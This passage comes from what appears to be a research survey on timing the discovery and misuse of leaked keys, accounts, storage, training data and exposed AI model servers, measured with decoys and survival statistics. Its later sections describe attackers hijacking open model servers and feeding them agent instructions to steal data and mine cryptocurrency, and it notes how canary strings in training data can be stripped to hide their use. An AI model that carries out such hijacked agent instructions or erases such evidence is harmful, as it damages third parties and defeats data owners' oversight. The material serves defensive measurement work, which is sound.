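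Reading the 34% this way also assumes that revocation is unrelated to how soon a key would have been used, which may well be false. GitHub's scanner and a thief's scanner look for the same pattern of characters, so both are likely to find a key in the standard format early. The revoked keys would then have been among the first that thieves used, and 34% would be too low. The data can't be used to check this, because nobody sees what would have happened to a revoked key, and *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls the assumption of independence untestable. The researcher can still calculate the extremes. The share is 30% if neither revoked key would have been used by minute 9, and 50% if both would have been.

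An owner can't revoke a leaked file, so applying a result about keys to weights requires the estimate without revocation. That means either relying on the untestable assumption or reporting the whole range from 30% to 50%. The same estimate is relevant to many real keys, because owners can replace them but often don't. In August 2026, Truffle Security found that the median leaked AWS key had never been replaced.

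Revocation also complicates comparisons between sites. If outsiders use fewer keys from one site than from another, attackers may search that site less, or the issuer may revoke keys posted there sooner. Young and colleagues call the whole difference the total effect, which is what matters to someone choosing where to host code. A researcher studying attackers wants what they call the direct effect, the part of the difference that isn't due to revocation.

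### Seventy-five repositories on a timer

In June 2026 Codatus published an experiment whose author put a live AWS key in each of 75 private, throwaway repositories, the project folders in which programmers keep code on GitHub. He made each repository public for one of five set periods, from 60 seconds to 12 hours, with 15 repositories per period, and logged every use of the keys.

The earliest use came at 6 minutes, and most first uses came around minute 8. The post opens by saying that a newly public repository stays undiscovered for 6 minutes. A week later, in the discussion thread *We made 75 private repos public on a timer*, its author, peternovakdev, said that this was "the earliest contact, not the typical one". He also disclosed that he was building a product in the same field, a monitor for changes to repository settings.

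The eight-minute figure covers only the repositories whose keys were used, so it isn't the typical wait either. Codatus counted three outside users of the keys, who reached 32, 8 and 2 repositories, but didn't say how many of these were the same. So between 32 and 42 repositories had at least one use, which leaves 33 to 43 with none.

None of the 60-second repositories had any outside use, so the overall share of 43% to 56% depends on how many of them the author chose to include and is not a general rate. Among the other 60 repositories, the share is 53% to 70%. At 53%, the median wait for those 60 would be the thirtieth shortest of only 32 recorded waits, which could be much longer than eight minutes.

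The set exposure periods are still the best feature of the design, because they limit when a key can be copied without limiting when it can be used. Of the 139 outside uses, 38 came after the repository was private again. If somebody had copied a key during a 60-second exposure and tried it ten minutes later, the log would have recorded the attempt.

The author could compare the five groups to estimate what share of keys outsiders had copied by the end of each period and later used. This would separate the time of copying from the time of first use, which the experiments with permanently public keys can't do. But Codatus published no counts for the four longer periods. The only known result is that none of the 15 keys left public for 60 seconds was copied and later used.

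The periods would also suit a Kaplan–Meier estimate of the time to first use in a repository that stays public. The author fixed each period in advance, so visitors couldn't affect when a repository went private. An analyst would treat each unused key as censored when its repository went private and ignore any first use after that. The curve would extend to 12 hours, but by the end it would be based on at most 15 repositories. The method requires the groups to be alike, and the post doesn't say whether the author assigned the periods at random or made all the repositories public at similar times of day.

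After an alert from GitHub, AWS also attached a policy that removed a key's dangerous permissions, between 4.5 and 9 hours after exposure. One operation still kept checking its captured keys for a day. The restriction was therefore a competing event for serious misuse, such as renting machines, but not for the first test of a key, so a study would be right to stop the clock there only when measuring the time to serious misuse.

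The experiment also can't show when somebody first read a repository. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked secrets, emailed the author about nine of the decoys, but he couldn't connect any of the 139 uses to the company. Evidently, at least some readers found a key and didn't use it. The number of such readers a study misses depends on the detection probability, which is the chance that an act leaves a trace the researcher can see.

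### When nobody uses any decoy

Suppose a researcher plants 20 decoys and nobody uses any of them. It doesn't follow that the true rate is zero. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive an upper limit for small medical trials that record no adverse events. If outsiders use each decoy with probability π, independently of the others, then the chance that all n stay unused is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this chance equal to 5% and solving for π gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably open:

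upper 95% limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 decoys the limit is 13.9%. Even if attackers were using one decoy in seven, a study of this size would detect no use about 5% of the time. For samples above 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* approximates the limit as 3 divided by the number of cases.

| Decoys planted, none used | Highest true rate still compatible (95% limit) | Example |
|---|---|---|
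| 1 | 95% | |
| 10 | 26% | Mouw's second run on GitLab |
| 15 | 18% | Codatus, 60-second repositories |
| 20 | 14% | |
| 59 | just under 5% | |
| 299 | just under 1% | |

Researchers can also use the formula to decide how many decoys to plant. To show that outsiders use fewer than 1% of decoys in some place, a researcher must plant 299 and see none of them used. No planted-key study described so far reports a sample of that size for a quiet site.

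A small test by Truffle Security shows how little can be concluded from one site where no decoy is used. The company put decoy keys in one public repository each on GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket. It logged 43 uses on GitHub and 2 on GitLab within the first hour, and none on Bitbucket in 48 hours. Bitbucket's limited search may explain the lack of use, but if each repository counts as one trial, the result is consistent with any true discovery rate up to 95%. Mouw's ten unused keys had not ruled out a moderate discovery rate on GitLab, and the two uses there support one.

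A count of zero also applies only to the period of the study. Visitors to Atlassian's paste site waited at least 12 hours before trying a key, so a researcher who stopped after ten hours would have recorded no attempts. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a zero result to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

Some decoys may never attract a visitor. Cure-rate models, developed for diseases from which some patients recover for good, allow for this. *A support vector machine-based cure rate model for interval censored data* uses a version that, without its adjustments for differences between patients, can be written as S(t) = (1 − π) + π·S₀(t). Here π is the share of units that will eventually experience the event, and S₀(t) is the survival function for those units alone. As t grows, S₀(t) falls to zero and the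 curve levels off at 1 − π.

In the invented example, the curve is flat from minute 9 to minute 60. The remaining keys may be in places where nobody looks, or a visitor who comes only once a day may not have arrived yet. An hour of data isn't enough to tell which. To claim that a decoy will never be used, a researcher has to keep watching long after the last recorded use.

### One scanner, many decoys

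Both the upper limit for zero results and the usual confidence intervals assume that each decoy is an independent trial. Planted keys often aren't, because a single program may visit all of them. If one scanner tries every new key on a site eight minutes after publication, a hundred decoys will give a hundred waits of eight minutes. The researcher then knows that scanner's delay precisely but has learned little about how soon a different scanner would arrive, or what would happen in a month when this one is switched off.

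A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough estimate of how much information is lost to correlation. If n decoys form a single group whose results have correlation ρ, they carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent decoys. For 75 decoys, that is about 1.1 independent decoys if the correlation is 0.9 and exactly one if it is perfect.

Codatus' data are heavily clustered, and a single operation accounts for most of the measured rate. It worked from two internet addresses, made 126 of the 139 outside uses and reached 32 repositories. If its owner had not run it that week, the other two users would have reached between 8 and 10 of the 75 repositories, or 11% to 13%.

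The same problem undermines the limit of 18% for the 60-second repositories, because that limit treats them as 15 separate trials. The author had expected even 60 seconds to be long enough for someone to catch a key, and he suspected that something delays the appearance of newly public repositories. If every scanner reads the same delayed feed, all 15 repositories were safe for the same reason. The lack of any caught keys is then good evidence of protection from that delay, for as long as GitHub keeps it, but it tells us little about anyone who watches by other means.

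Counting internet addresses doesn't reveal how many independent visitors there were. Comparitech believed that most of its attackers used proxies, intermediary computers that let one person send each request from a different address. Codatus grouped its visitors by hosting company, software and pattern of calls, which is more informative, though two operators with the same tool and host could still look like one.

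A researcher can allow for clustering in the analysis if she has enough groups. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) uses Kaplan–Meier to estimate how long security flaws in the Linux operating system remain unfixed. The same flaw can occur in several maintained versions, so the records for one flaw are not independent. To measure the uncertainty, the researchers repeatedly drew random samples of flaws, keeping all the records of each flaw together, and recalculated the curve for each sample.

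The equivalent for decoys would be to resample whole visitors instead of single keys, but three visitors are too few, and the unused decoys belong to no visitor. It is better to resample batches of keys. If a researcher plants five keys a week for 15 weeks instead of 75 in one week, scanners have time to appear and disappear between batches. She can then resample whole weeks, including both used and unused keys, and see how much the curve changes. The experiment uses the same number of keys but takes more than three months.

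## Decoy accounts, files and training data

Researchers learn little from a decoy key beyond when someone tried to use it. Decoy mailboxes, customer lists and document folders give an intruder something to read and take, so researchers can track more of what the intruder does.

### A hundred decoy mailboxes

For *What Happens After You Are Pwnd* (2016), Onaolapo, Mariconti and Stringhini created 100 Gmail accounts for employees of an invented company. They filled each account with 200 to 300 emails from the archive made public after the energy company Enron collapsed, changing the names and dates. A hidden script reported every email that a visitor opened, starred or sent. A second program logged in regularly and saved Gmail's list of visits, with times and locations. Outgoing mail went to the researchers' server, so no spam reached anyone.

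The researchers then leaked 50 of the passwords on paste sites, 30 on underground forums, and 20 by logging in from machines they had infected with password-stealing malware. They watched the accounts for about seven months.

| Where the password leaked | Accounts | Accounts visited | Visits | Share of visits that began within 25 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paste sites | 50 | 41 | 144 | 80% |
| Underground forums | 30 | 30 | 125 | 60% |
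| Malware | 20 | 19 | 57 | 40% |

Gmail gives each browser an identifier, and the researchers counted each identifier once per account as a visit. The last column is therefore a share of visits, not of accounts. An account with five visitors counts five times, and the ten accounts that nobody opened don't count at all. At most 40 of the 50 paste-site accounts had a visitor by day 25, because the ten passwords posted on Russian paste sites went unused for more than two months. Most paste-site accounts had their first visitor within a few days, which is slow compared with the minutes that decoy keys last on GitHub.

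Onaolapo and colleagues sorted the 326 visits into four types. In 224 "curious" visits, the visitor logged in and did nothing else. In 82 visits, "gold diggers" searched for valuable information, such as financial documents. In 36, "hijackers" changed the password and locked the owner out. Spammers sent spam from eight accounts. The types overlap, since every spammer also hijacked or searched the account. The curious group may include experienced thieves who recognised a fake and left, so the labels are an uncertain guide to motive.

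Visits to the accounts exposed to malware followed a different timetable, jumping about 30 days after the leak and again after about 100 days. Before the jumps, visitors had only checked that the passwords worked, while later visitors searched the mail. Onaolapo and colleagues suggest that the thieves had sold the passwords by then, or had come back themselves. In the thefts of AI keys that Wiz investigated, someone also tested a key early and exploited it days later. All but one of the 57 visits to the malware-exposed accounts came through Tor, a network that conceals a user's location.

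Google had switched off its filter for suspicious logins, which would otherwise have blocked most of the visits. The experiment's times therefore show when outsiders had the password and tried it, but a real owner protected by the filter might have lost nothing. Hijackers who changed a password also shut out the researchers' monitoring program, and Google blocked 42 accounts for suspicious activity. These losses have little effect on times to the first visit, but times to later acts, such as a second sale, would be censored for a large part of the sample. In *Email Babel* (2017), a follow-up with accounts leaked on ordinary and dark-web paste sites, the researchers recovered some of the hijacked accounts and continued the experiment.

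A cheaper design puts traceable links inside a decoy file, so the same decoy can record both reading and a first attempt at use. For *Honey Sheets* (2016), researchers leaked five spreadsheets of invented financial data on a paste site, with nine such links in each. Over 72 days, they saw people open the spreadsheets and try some of the links.

### The invented consumers

In 2017 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, tested what happens to leaked personal details. Yeung and Salsburg, in *Tracking the Use of Leaked Consumer Data*, describe about 100 invented consumers, each with a name, address, phone number, email account, password and means of payment. FTC staff posted the whole list twice on a site popular for leaked credentials. CNNMoney's *Identity thieves used stolen data 9 minutes after it was posted online* gives the dates as 27 April and 4 May.

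As a control, they monitored the accounts for a week before the first posting and logged one unauthorised attempt. They logged 119 in the week after the first posting and 1,108 in the week after the second. The control makes it very likely that the postings caused the attempts, which the planted-key experiments had to assume. In two weeks, thieves tried to charge $12,825.53 to the invented credit cards at merchants including hotels, a dating service and a pizza place. That total includes repeated attempts and preauthorizations.

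The first attempt came an hour and a half after the first posting, but only nine minutes passed between the second posting and the first attempt that followed it. CNNMoney's headline uses the shorter time, as Comparitech's did for keys. There were effectively only two trials, because everyone who found a posting found all the consumers' data at once. The second posting also differed in format and time of day, and a Twitter bot picked it up. According to CyberScoop, the bot looked for data useful to identity thieves, and this exposure might explain the faster attempt. The second posting had about 550 views, compared with about 100 for the first.

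The attempt nine minutes after the second posting may also not have been a response to it, because the staff posted the same data both times and people who had copied it in April could still have been using it in May. If those people had kept making 119 attempts a week at random times, any given nine-minute window would have had about a 10% chance of containing at least one. The second posting probably did trigger the attempt, but using a new list of consumers would have removed the doubt.

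### Decoy storage folders

Weights and training data are usually kept in cloud storage. The best evidence on how outsiders find exposed storage comes from *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (Izhikevich, Savage and colleagues, 2023). Amazon calls a top-level storage folder a bucket. There is no public list of buckets, so an outsider must guess a bucket's exact name or find it written down.

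In February 2022 the researchers opened 112 decoy buckets to the public for six months. They gave 48 of them names that combined a company, university or government body with a word such as "production" or "private". Others had names that popular guessing tools try, or that contained words such as "bitcoin". Forty had random 16-character names that nobody could plausibly guess. The researchers leaked 20 of these names, for example on GitHub, on Pastebin and in a tweet, and kept the rest secret. Every bucket held the same nine files, including a fake client list, mailbox files and a private login key.

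Copying files from the buckets evidently took much longer than finding the buckets. The fastest discovery among the 112 buckets came after 40 minutes, when somebody listed the contents of "walmartdownload". The first upload by a stranger came on day 10 and contained instructions for making the bucket private. Nobody successfully downloaded a file until day 27. The average time to a first download was 78 days, even without counting the buckets from which nobody downloaded anything, including the controls.

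Buckets named after companies had visits from an average of 195 internet addresses each over the six months, compared with about six for buckets with leaked random names and about one for the control buckets. *Using honeybuckets to characterize cloud storage scanning in the wild* (APNIC, 2024), a summary by one of the researchers, concludes that visitors found buckets by guessing names and not through leaked links. That is slightly too strong, since the leaked buckets had more visitors than the controls. But scanners that quickly try keys posted on GitHub apparently made little use of links to buckets with meaningless names.

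This matches what happened with Ben Ari's two storage folders, which nobody used until he posted their addresses, but it rests on far more decoys. A developer who leaves weights in a bucket with a random name probably has longer before someone finds them than one who names the bucket after the company. The 78 days can't be assumed to apply to weights, because the decoys offered client lists and mailboxes, and a thief who wants those may have no use for a model. A thief who wants a model would also have a strong reason to copy it at once.

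In October 2022 Izhikevich and colleagues opened another 120 buckets for a month, named after 60 large US companies. Buckets named after technology companies were visited from the most IP addresses, 28 on average, and the two named after Nvidia were visited from 44 each. Every bucket contained a document with login details for a honeypot server. According to the document, the server belonged to an outside contractor, so visitors had no legitimate reason to try logging in. The password in the document changed every hour, so when somebody tried one, the researchers could tell which hour's copy it came from, and often which download.

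The decoy document contained login details, so the researchers could measure how often copying led to use, which most decoys do not measure. According to APNIC, 182 addresses downloaded the document, and eight actors tried the login details during the six months that the researchers monitored the server. Since nearly all actors used a single address, roughly 4% of those who copied the document went on to use it. The fastest actor found the bucket, copied the document and attempted to log in within three minutes, from addresses belonging to a company that sells security testing. Another took 24 hours and tried all thousand possibilities for a three-digit code that the document's instructions required but did not supply.

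Owners of exposed storage may get little warning. Amazon wrote to the researchers after nine days about two of the 120 buckets. *Stratosphere* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which decoy buckets received unsolicited traffic within 24 hours. In that study, Amazon seemed to take months to notify the owners of exposed storage, and in one case years.

### Markers in training data

If a thief trains a model on a stolen dataset and lets other people query the model, its answers may contain detectable traces of the data. Owners can make detection more likely by planting markers in the data in advance.

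The simplest marker is a canary string, a unique text such as a long random code. A researcher gives the model the first half and checks whether it produces the second. If the second half is 16 random hexadecimal characters, a model that has never seen it has about a 1 in 18 billion billion chance of guessing it. A correct answer is therefore almost conclusive evidence that the model was trained on the string, but a wrong answer is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because a model can learn from a document without memorizing a random code in it.

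The owner can also plant an invented fact in the training data, such as the birth town of a chemist who never existed, and later ask a suspect model where she was born. Unlike a canary string, an invented fact can survive rewording and translation. But a model may guess the town, particularly if the chemist's name suggests a country. The owner should therefore pick the town at random from a long list of plausible ones, and check how often models trained before the leak give the same answer. The owner's own model may also learn the invented fact as true.

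*Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) introduces a third kind of marker, for authors who suspect that a company has trained on their books. A copyright trap is a made-up passage inserted in the original text. The researcher tests whether the model assigns the passage a higher probability than expected for text it hasn't trained on, so the model doesn't need to recite it. The test requires the model's probabilities for each word, which anyone who has the weights can calculate but many commercial services don't provide.

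The usual measure of surprise is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the passage, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i, given the tokens before it. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. Training on the passage raises the probabilities and so lowers the perplexity.

### False positives

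Low perplexity alone doesn't prove that a model was trained on a text. A standard legal notice has low perplexity for any model trained on similar notices. Comparing suspected training texts with texts written later can also mislead, because last year's news may have higher perplexity than older news simply because its people and events are unfamiliar to the model. The difference in perplexity can then look like evidence of training even if it only reflects when the texts were written.

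A data owner can limit the risk of falsely accusing a model of training on her data by choosing a decoy passage at random. Before publishing anything, she generates 1,000 similar passages, picks one at random to plant, and keeps the other 999 secret. Later she ranks all 1,000 by perplexity under the suspect model. If the model never trained on the planted passage, that passage is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance that it lands among the ten lowest is exactly 1%. The owner doesn't need to know how the model works, but she does need to account for the number of tests she runs. Testing 100 models that never trained on the passage would produce one false accusation on average at this threshold.

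Meeus and colleagues also randomized which traps they inserted. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model from scratch on data that included books with traps, so they knew exactly what its training data contained. They could detect long passages repeated many times with an AUC of 0.75, meaning that a passage from the training data had a 75% chance of getting a more suspicious score than one that was left out. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test would give 1.

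Meeus and colleagues call this reliable detection, but that overstates what a single trap can do. Suppose the scores of planted and unplanted passages follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.75, a test that wrongly flags 5% of unplanted passages would then catch only about 24% of planted ones. An owner who thought there was a 50% chance that a company had used her data would lower that estimate only to 44% after a negative result. Averaging the scores of ten independent traps would raise the detection rate to about 91%. But ten traps in one dataset may not be independent, because the same cleaning step may remove them all.

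### Why repetition and size matter

Training adjusts a model's weights slightly to make each passage more probable. A single appearance among billions of passages has little effect, and later training may undo it, but each repetition pushes the weights in the same direction again. Longer passages are also easier to detect, because the test can add up small differences over more tokens.

Larger models generally have more capacity to store rare passages. According to Meeus and colleagues, existing tests work well on models that memorize a lot but fail on medium-sized models of around a billion parameters, which don't naturally do so. They designed their traps for those models and tested them on one that is small by current standards. A large model might retain a trap after fewer repetitions, but it would also train on far more text, so an owner can't tell from the 2024 experiment how many repetitions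 are needed.

### Two clocks

A model can reproduce text that it was never trained on. Many AI services search the web or a database when a user asks a question, and pass the results to the model along with the question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, and it can put planted text in an answer within hours. Text that reaches a model through training can't appear in an answer until somebody has trained the model and given others access to it. When a planted marker appears in an answer, the researcher therefore has to determine whether it came from a search or from training to know which delay was measured.

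The best-known example of a decoy being picked up quickly is an allegation in a lawsuit. In October 2025 the discussion site Reddit sued Perplexity, which answers users' questions from web sources, and three companies that collect search results. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) describes a test post that only Google's search engine could crawl and that was not otherwise accessible anywhere on the internet. Reddit alleges that queries to Perplexity produced the post's contents "within hours". It argues that Perplexity or its suppliers must have copied the text from Google's results.

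The defendants dispute the case, and SerpApi, one of the data companies, says it strongly disagrees with the allegations. Perplexity argued that buying scraped data doesn't make it liable and that Reddit relied on a "daisy chain" of steps, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026). On 31 July 2026 a federal judge let most of the claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act proceed. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the judge found the allegations plausible, which is all a ruling at this stage requires. No court has established what happened to the test post.

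Even if Reddit is right, "within hours" includes Google's delay in listing the post and Reddit's delay in asking Perplexity about it. If Perplexity looks up sources only after a question arrives, nobody may have copied the post until Reddit's staff asked. The figure would then mostly reflect how fast Google lists new pages, much as Meli and colleagues' 20 seconds reflected GitHub's search service. Reddit's complaint also describes only one post and doesn't mention a control, such as a similar post that was also hidden from Google.

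The test provides no evidence about training. Reddit's complaint describes a database that feeds another company's model, and reports that Perplexity denied training any models on Reddit content. Yet *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* (Weld, 2026) describes the data as sold to Perplexity for training. The test post therefore cannot show that leaked text can enter a trained model within hours. A researcher can distinguish training from search by switching off the search function or, if the model's weights are public, by running it offline on her own machine.

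Finding a marker in a released model gives only an upper bound on the time to exploitation. Suppose a dataset leaks on 1 January, and a company releases one model on 1 April and another on 1 October. A marker turns up in the October model. The company or its supplier obtained the data at some point in those nine months, and the company trained on them before the release. Recording nine months as the time to exploitation would overstate it, perhaps by a lot, because the thief may have copied the data in the first week and then waited for the next training run. If the company truthfully states when it stopped collecting training text, that date gives a tighter bound.

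Not finding the marker in the April model is good evidence that the use began later only if the test would almost certainly have found a marker that was there. A single trap that is detected 24% of the time doesn't meet that condition, so the interval should still extend back to 1 January. If the company keeps its model private, the owner has nothing to test, and the wait remains censored however long she watches.

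### When markers fail

Deduplication, the removal of repeated text before training, weakens traps that depend on repetition because it can reduce a thousand copies of a passage to one. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) addresses this with "fuzzy" traps, whose copies differ slightly so that a search for exact duplicates misses them. Filters that remove garbled or foreign-language text could also remove traps. The researchers doubt that current filters would remove fuzzy traps, because the passages resemble human writing, but they leave the wide range of possible filters to future work. They also concede that an informed and motivated adversary could target the traps. Someone who knowingly trains on stolen data is more likely to be such an adversary than a company that collects web pages in bulk.

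A positive result can also implicate the wrong party if the data was resold. If a marked dataset passes from a thief to a data broker and then to a model developer, the marker shows that the developer's model learned the text, but not that the developer stole it or knew where it came from. As with decoy keys, owners can use a different marker in each location to identify which copy leaked, but not how many parties handled it afterwards. The time from exposure to release therefore includes any time taken by resales.

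The owner can also spread a marker by accident. If she publishes it in an article, later models may learn it from there. They might also learn it if she sends the full text to a commercial model during a test and the provider trains on users' messages. She can avoid this by keeping markers secret and using a new one for each test, or by testing on her own hardware where the weights are available.

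Some canary strings cannot be kept secret, because the makers of AI tests put them in every file so that developers can identify those files and leave them out of training. If a developer removes the whole file as intended, the string's absence from the model correctly indicates that the file wasn't used. But a developer could also delete only the string and train on the rest, which removes the evidence that the data was used. The developer can also leave the string in the training data and block it from the model's answers. That would defeat a test that relies on the answers, but someone with the weights could still measure the string's perplexity.

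## Decoy AI servers

Developers sometimes expose a model server instead of a key or a folder. Researchers run honeypots that imitate such servers to learn how soon strangers connect and what they do.

### How to imitate a model server

*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes Ollure, a honeypot that contains no model but imitates Ollama, a popular free program for running AI models on one's own machines. Ollama doesn't ask for a password by default, and Shodan, a search engine for devices on the internet, lists nearly 20,000 Ollama servers.

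A program can request Ollama's version and a list of its models, send a prompt to a model, or have Ollama download, create, upload or delete one. The honeypot Ollure responds to all these requests in the correct format and lists well-known models such as Llama 3.1. The researchers timed a real copy of Ollama and made Ollure about as slow. A prompt takes two to three seconds, plus 52 to 54 more if the visitor switches to a model that a real server would first have to load. A request to download a model with eight billion parameters takes 512 seconds, although Ollure downloads nothing.

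Researchers classify honeypots by how much of the real service they reproduce. A low-interaction honeypot provides only the outline of a service. For example, the simpler version of Ollure gives the same reply to every prompt and does not track earlier requests. A medium-interaction honeypot has some working functions. Ollure's medium-interaction version adjusts its list of models based on what each visitor has done, and it can do simple sums or repeat a word on request. A high-interaction honeypot offers the full service, which for an AI server would mean a real model.

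A more interactive decoy is more convincing, but it also costs more and carries more risk. A real model needs expensive hardware, and visitors could use it for their own work, including attacks on other people. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) rejects a real model because of the cost, because its answers would vary in ways that make the data harder to analyse, and because attackers could manipulate it. The paper's low-interaction honeypot imitates 14 AI services and replies from prewritten sets, with 40 to 60 variants for answers to prompts. An operating system rule blocks new outbound connections, so even a programming error couldn't turn the honeypot into a relay for attacks. However, a visitor can discover that there is no model by asking a question with a checkable answer. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* describes the same trade-off, in which attackers can use a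 permissive decoy to harm others, but researchers learn almost nothing from an obviously fake one.

A decoy's level of interaction matters most for timing the later part of a visit. A low-interaction decoy can record when someone finds the server and lists its models about as well as a real server could. But a visitor who wants real work done will probably leave after a canned answer, so the researcher can record the attempted exploitation but not how long it would have lasted. The two versions of Ollure drew visitors from similar numbers of internet addresses, 1,799 for low interaction and 1,859 for medium, which suggests that realism had little effect on whether visitors found them.

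### From the first scan to an attempted use

Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* gives the clearest timeline. It describes an experiment, documented in April 2026, in which an investigator made a Raspberry Pi, a small and cheap computer, look like a powerful AI server. A script answered requests by choosing the most suitable of 500 responses saved from a real model. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, found the server within three hours after it went live, and requests about what it could do began an hour later.

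Shodan's own visit is harmless, but it publishes what it finds, so other people don't have to scan the internet themselves. QiAnXin XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* describes malware that collects the addresses of AI servers from Shodan and scans those first. Elzer and colleagues saw signs of the same behavior. Only 1,072 of the 2,793 IP addresses that visited their server requested its front page. The others may have already known from an index what was there, or they may have gone straight to Ollama's standard API paths without checking.

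The visitor then usually asks for the list of models and sends a test question. Stevens (2026) examined honeypot logs in which the question was always the title of his paper, *How many states are there in the United States?* He concluded that the senders were looking for open models to use, not necessarily to break into. The question serves as validation, because a correct answer shows that the model works.

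Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* explains that someone trying to actually use a stranger's server connects it to an AI agent, a program that uses a model to plan and carry out tasks. After a short "hello" to check that the server answers, the agent sends its full instructions and a list of the tools it can use. Visitors to the Raspberry Pi asked it to extract information from a microprocessor's documentation and to write an erotic novel. The investigator counted 175 active attempts to hijack the model in the last week of the month-long experiment, but Kaspersky doesn't say when the first one came.

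Symantec's honeypot captured a more dangerous use in the summer of 2026, when one group sent it instructions to find further targets, steal data and install cryptocurrency-mining software. The instructions came with about 74 tools and allowed the agent to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval, according to Help Net Security. The honeypot carried out none of them. Neither Help Net Security nor Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reports how long the honeypot had been running when the instructions arrived.

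Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, describe a supply chain that their employer, Pillar Security, observed through a honeypot between December 2025 and January 2026. A network of automated scanners listed exposed AI servers, and machines linked to an online marketplace tested them. On average, the tests came 2 to 8 hours after public scanning. The marketplace sold access to models at 40% to 60% below the normal price.

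That interval starts with a scan, so it leaves out the time between exposure and the scan. If Shodan takes three hours to find a server, as it did with the Raspberry Pi, validation would come about 5 to 11 hours after exposure. This estimate is rough because it adds a single result from one experiment to an average from another. Zenity Labs also reports attempts to exploit software flaws within a day of the flaws' publication, but the server may have been exposed for months by then.

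The end user of stolen AI access may not know it is stolen. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* summarises a case from August 2026 in which somebody included a honeypot in an offer of "free" AI models. The honeypot received a real coding session, with the user's file listings and working history. A researcher who counted every visitor as an attacker would have included this user.

### Eighty-four days of OllamaDrama

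Elzer and colleagues ran four copies of Ollure from 29 June to 20 September 2026. They placed a low-interaction and a medium-interaction copy with DigitalOcean, a cloud company, in Frankfurt, and another pair on their university's network. They didn't advertise any of the four. Together the decoys logged 290,887 requests.

| What visitors asked for | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the server or its models | 230,841 | 79.4% |
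| A model's response to a prompt or other input | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| Downloading, creating, uploading or deleting a model | 3,983 | 1.4% |

Nearly a fifth of the traffic appeared to be attempts to use a model, but about three quarters of the prompts were greetings, sums, or requests to repeat or reverse a word. Sums alone made up more than half. People have little reason to use a stranger's AI server for such simple tasks, so these prompts were almost certainly automated tests, which count as validation rather than exploitation.

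Some visitors tried to make the server reveal passwords and private files, run mining software, or download models from unknown sources. Several tried to create a model that would ask its users for a Bitcoin donation. Others supplied tools for reading and writing files, apparently to use the model as an agent. Only 19 prompts asked for plainly harmful content such as instructions for making illegal drugs.

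The cloud decoys received 223,288 requests and the university decoys 67,599, a ratio of 3.3 to 1. The difference in visitors was smaller, with about 1,400 addresses contacting each cloud decoy and 700 to 900 contacting each university decoy. Much of the remaining gap comes from very few visitors. One address sent 63,690 requests to one low-interaction decoy, which must have been the cloud one because the university's low-interaction decoy logged only 47,134 requests in total. Without that address, the ratio falls to 2.4 to 1.

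About 65% of the addresses contacted only one of the four decoys, and 8% contacted all four. If most visitors had scanned the whole internet from a fixed address, far more addresses should have contacted all four. Elzer and colleagues suggest that either a few actors do the large-scale scanning or groups spread it over many addresses.

The researchers don't report how long any decoy was online before its first visitor arrived. They have published their data, so someone else could calculate this if the records include exact start times. But that would give only four waiting times, all beginning around the same date, and one scanner could account for several of them, as with planted keys.

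InferD gives only a rough time for its first probes, which arrived "within hours" of exposure. Hammouchi and Lenzini ran InferD on one server for eight weeks between May and July 2026 and call the exercise a test of the instrument, not a measurement study. They found that a substantial share of its visitors belonged to known scanning services. The first contact with a decoy server may therefore be harmless, like the first use of a decoy key in Pack's experiment, which came from AWS.

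InferD could also detect the use of decoy credentials. It recorded no use of them, but Hammouchi and Lenzini hadn't put any into circulation, so the result doesn't show that thieves ignore them.

### Requests, addresses, sessions and actors

In OllamaDrama, the median visitor sent a given decoy only two or three requests, while one address sent 22% of the 290,887 total. That total averages one request every 100 seconds per decoy over 84 days and four decoys, which can give a misleading impression of constant attack.

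A request is a single message to the server. An address is where the message appears to come from. As with decoy keys, an address doesn't show how many people are behind it. A session is a group of requests that the researcher decides to treat as one visit. Ollure's medium version starts a new session when 30 minutes pass without a request from the same address and software. With a limit of five minutes, the same traffic would produce more sessions. An actor is the person or group behind the traffic.

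The table compares several honeypots. One of them, HIVE-AI, imitated five AI services at a single site. Elzer and colleagues discuss it as related work.

| Honeypot | Period | Traffic recorded | Addresses | Requests per address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollure, four decoys (Elzer and colleagues) | 84 days | 290,887 requests | 2,793 | 104 |
| InferD (Hammouchi and Lenzini) | 8 weeks | 24,192 requests | 2,342 | 10 |
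| HIVE-AI | 20 days | 16,682 requests | 1,229 | 14 |
| Raspberry Pi (Kaspersky) | about a month | over 113,000 requests | thousands | unknown |
| Symantec (Infosecurity Magazine) | set-up to October 2026 | over 127,000 requests | tens of thousands | about 6 at most |
| Pillar Security (Cohen and Fogel) | 36 to 40 days | 35,000 sessions | not given | unknown |

InferD and Ollure had similar numbers of visiting addresses, but Ollure logged twelve times as many requests. The difference reflects how often a few programs repeated their requests more than how many people were interested. On the Raspberry Pi, only 23% of requests were attempts to find or exploit AI services.

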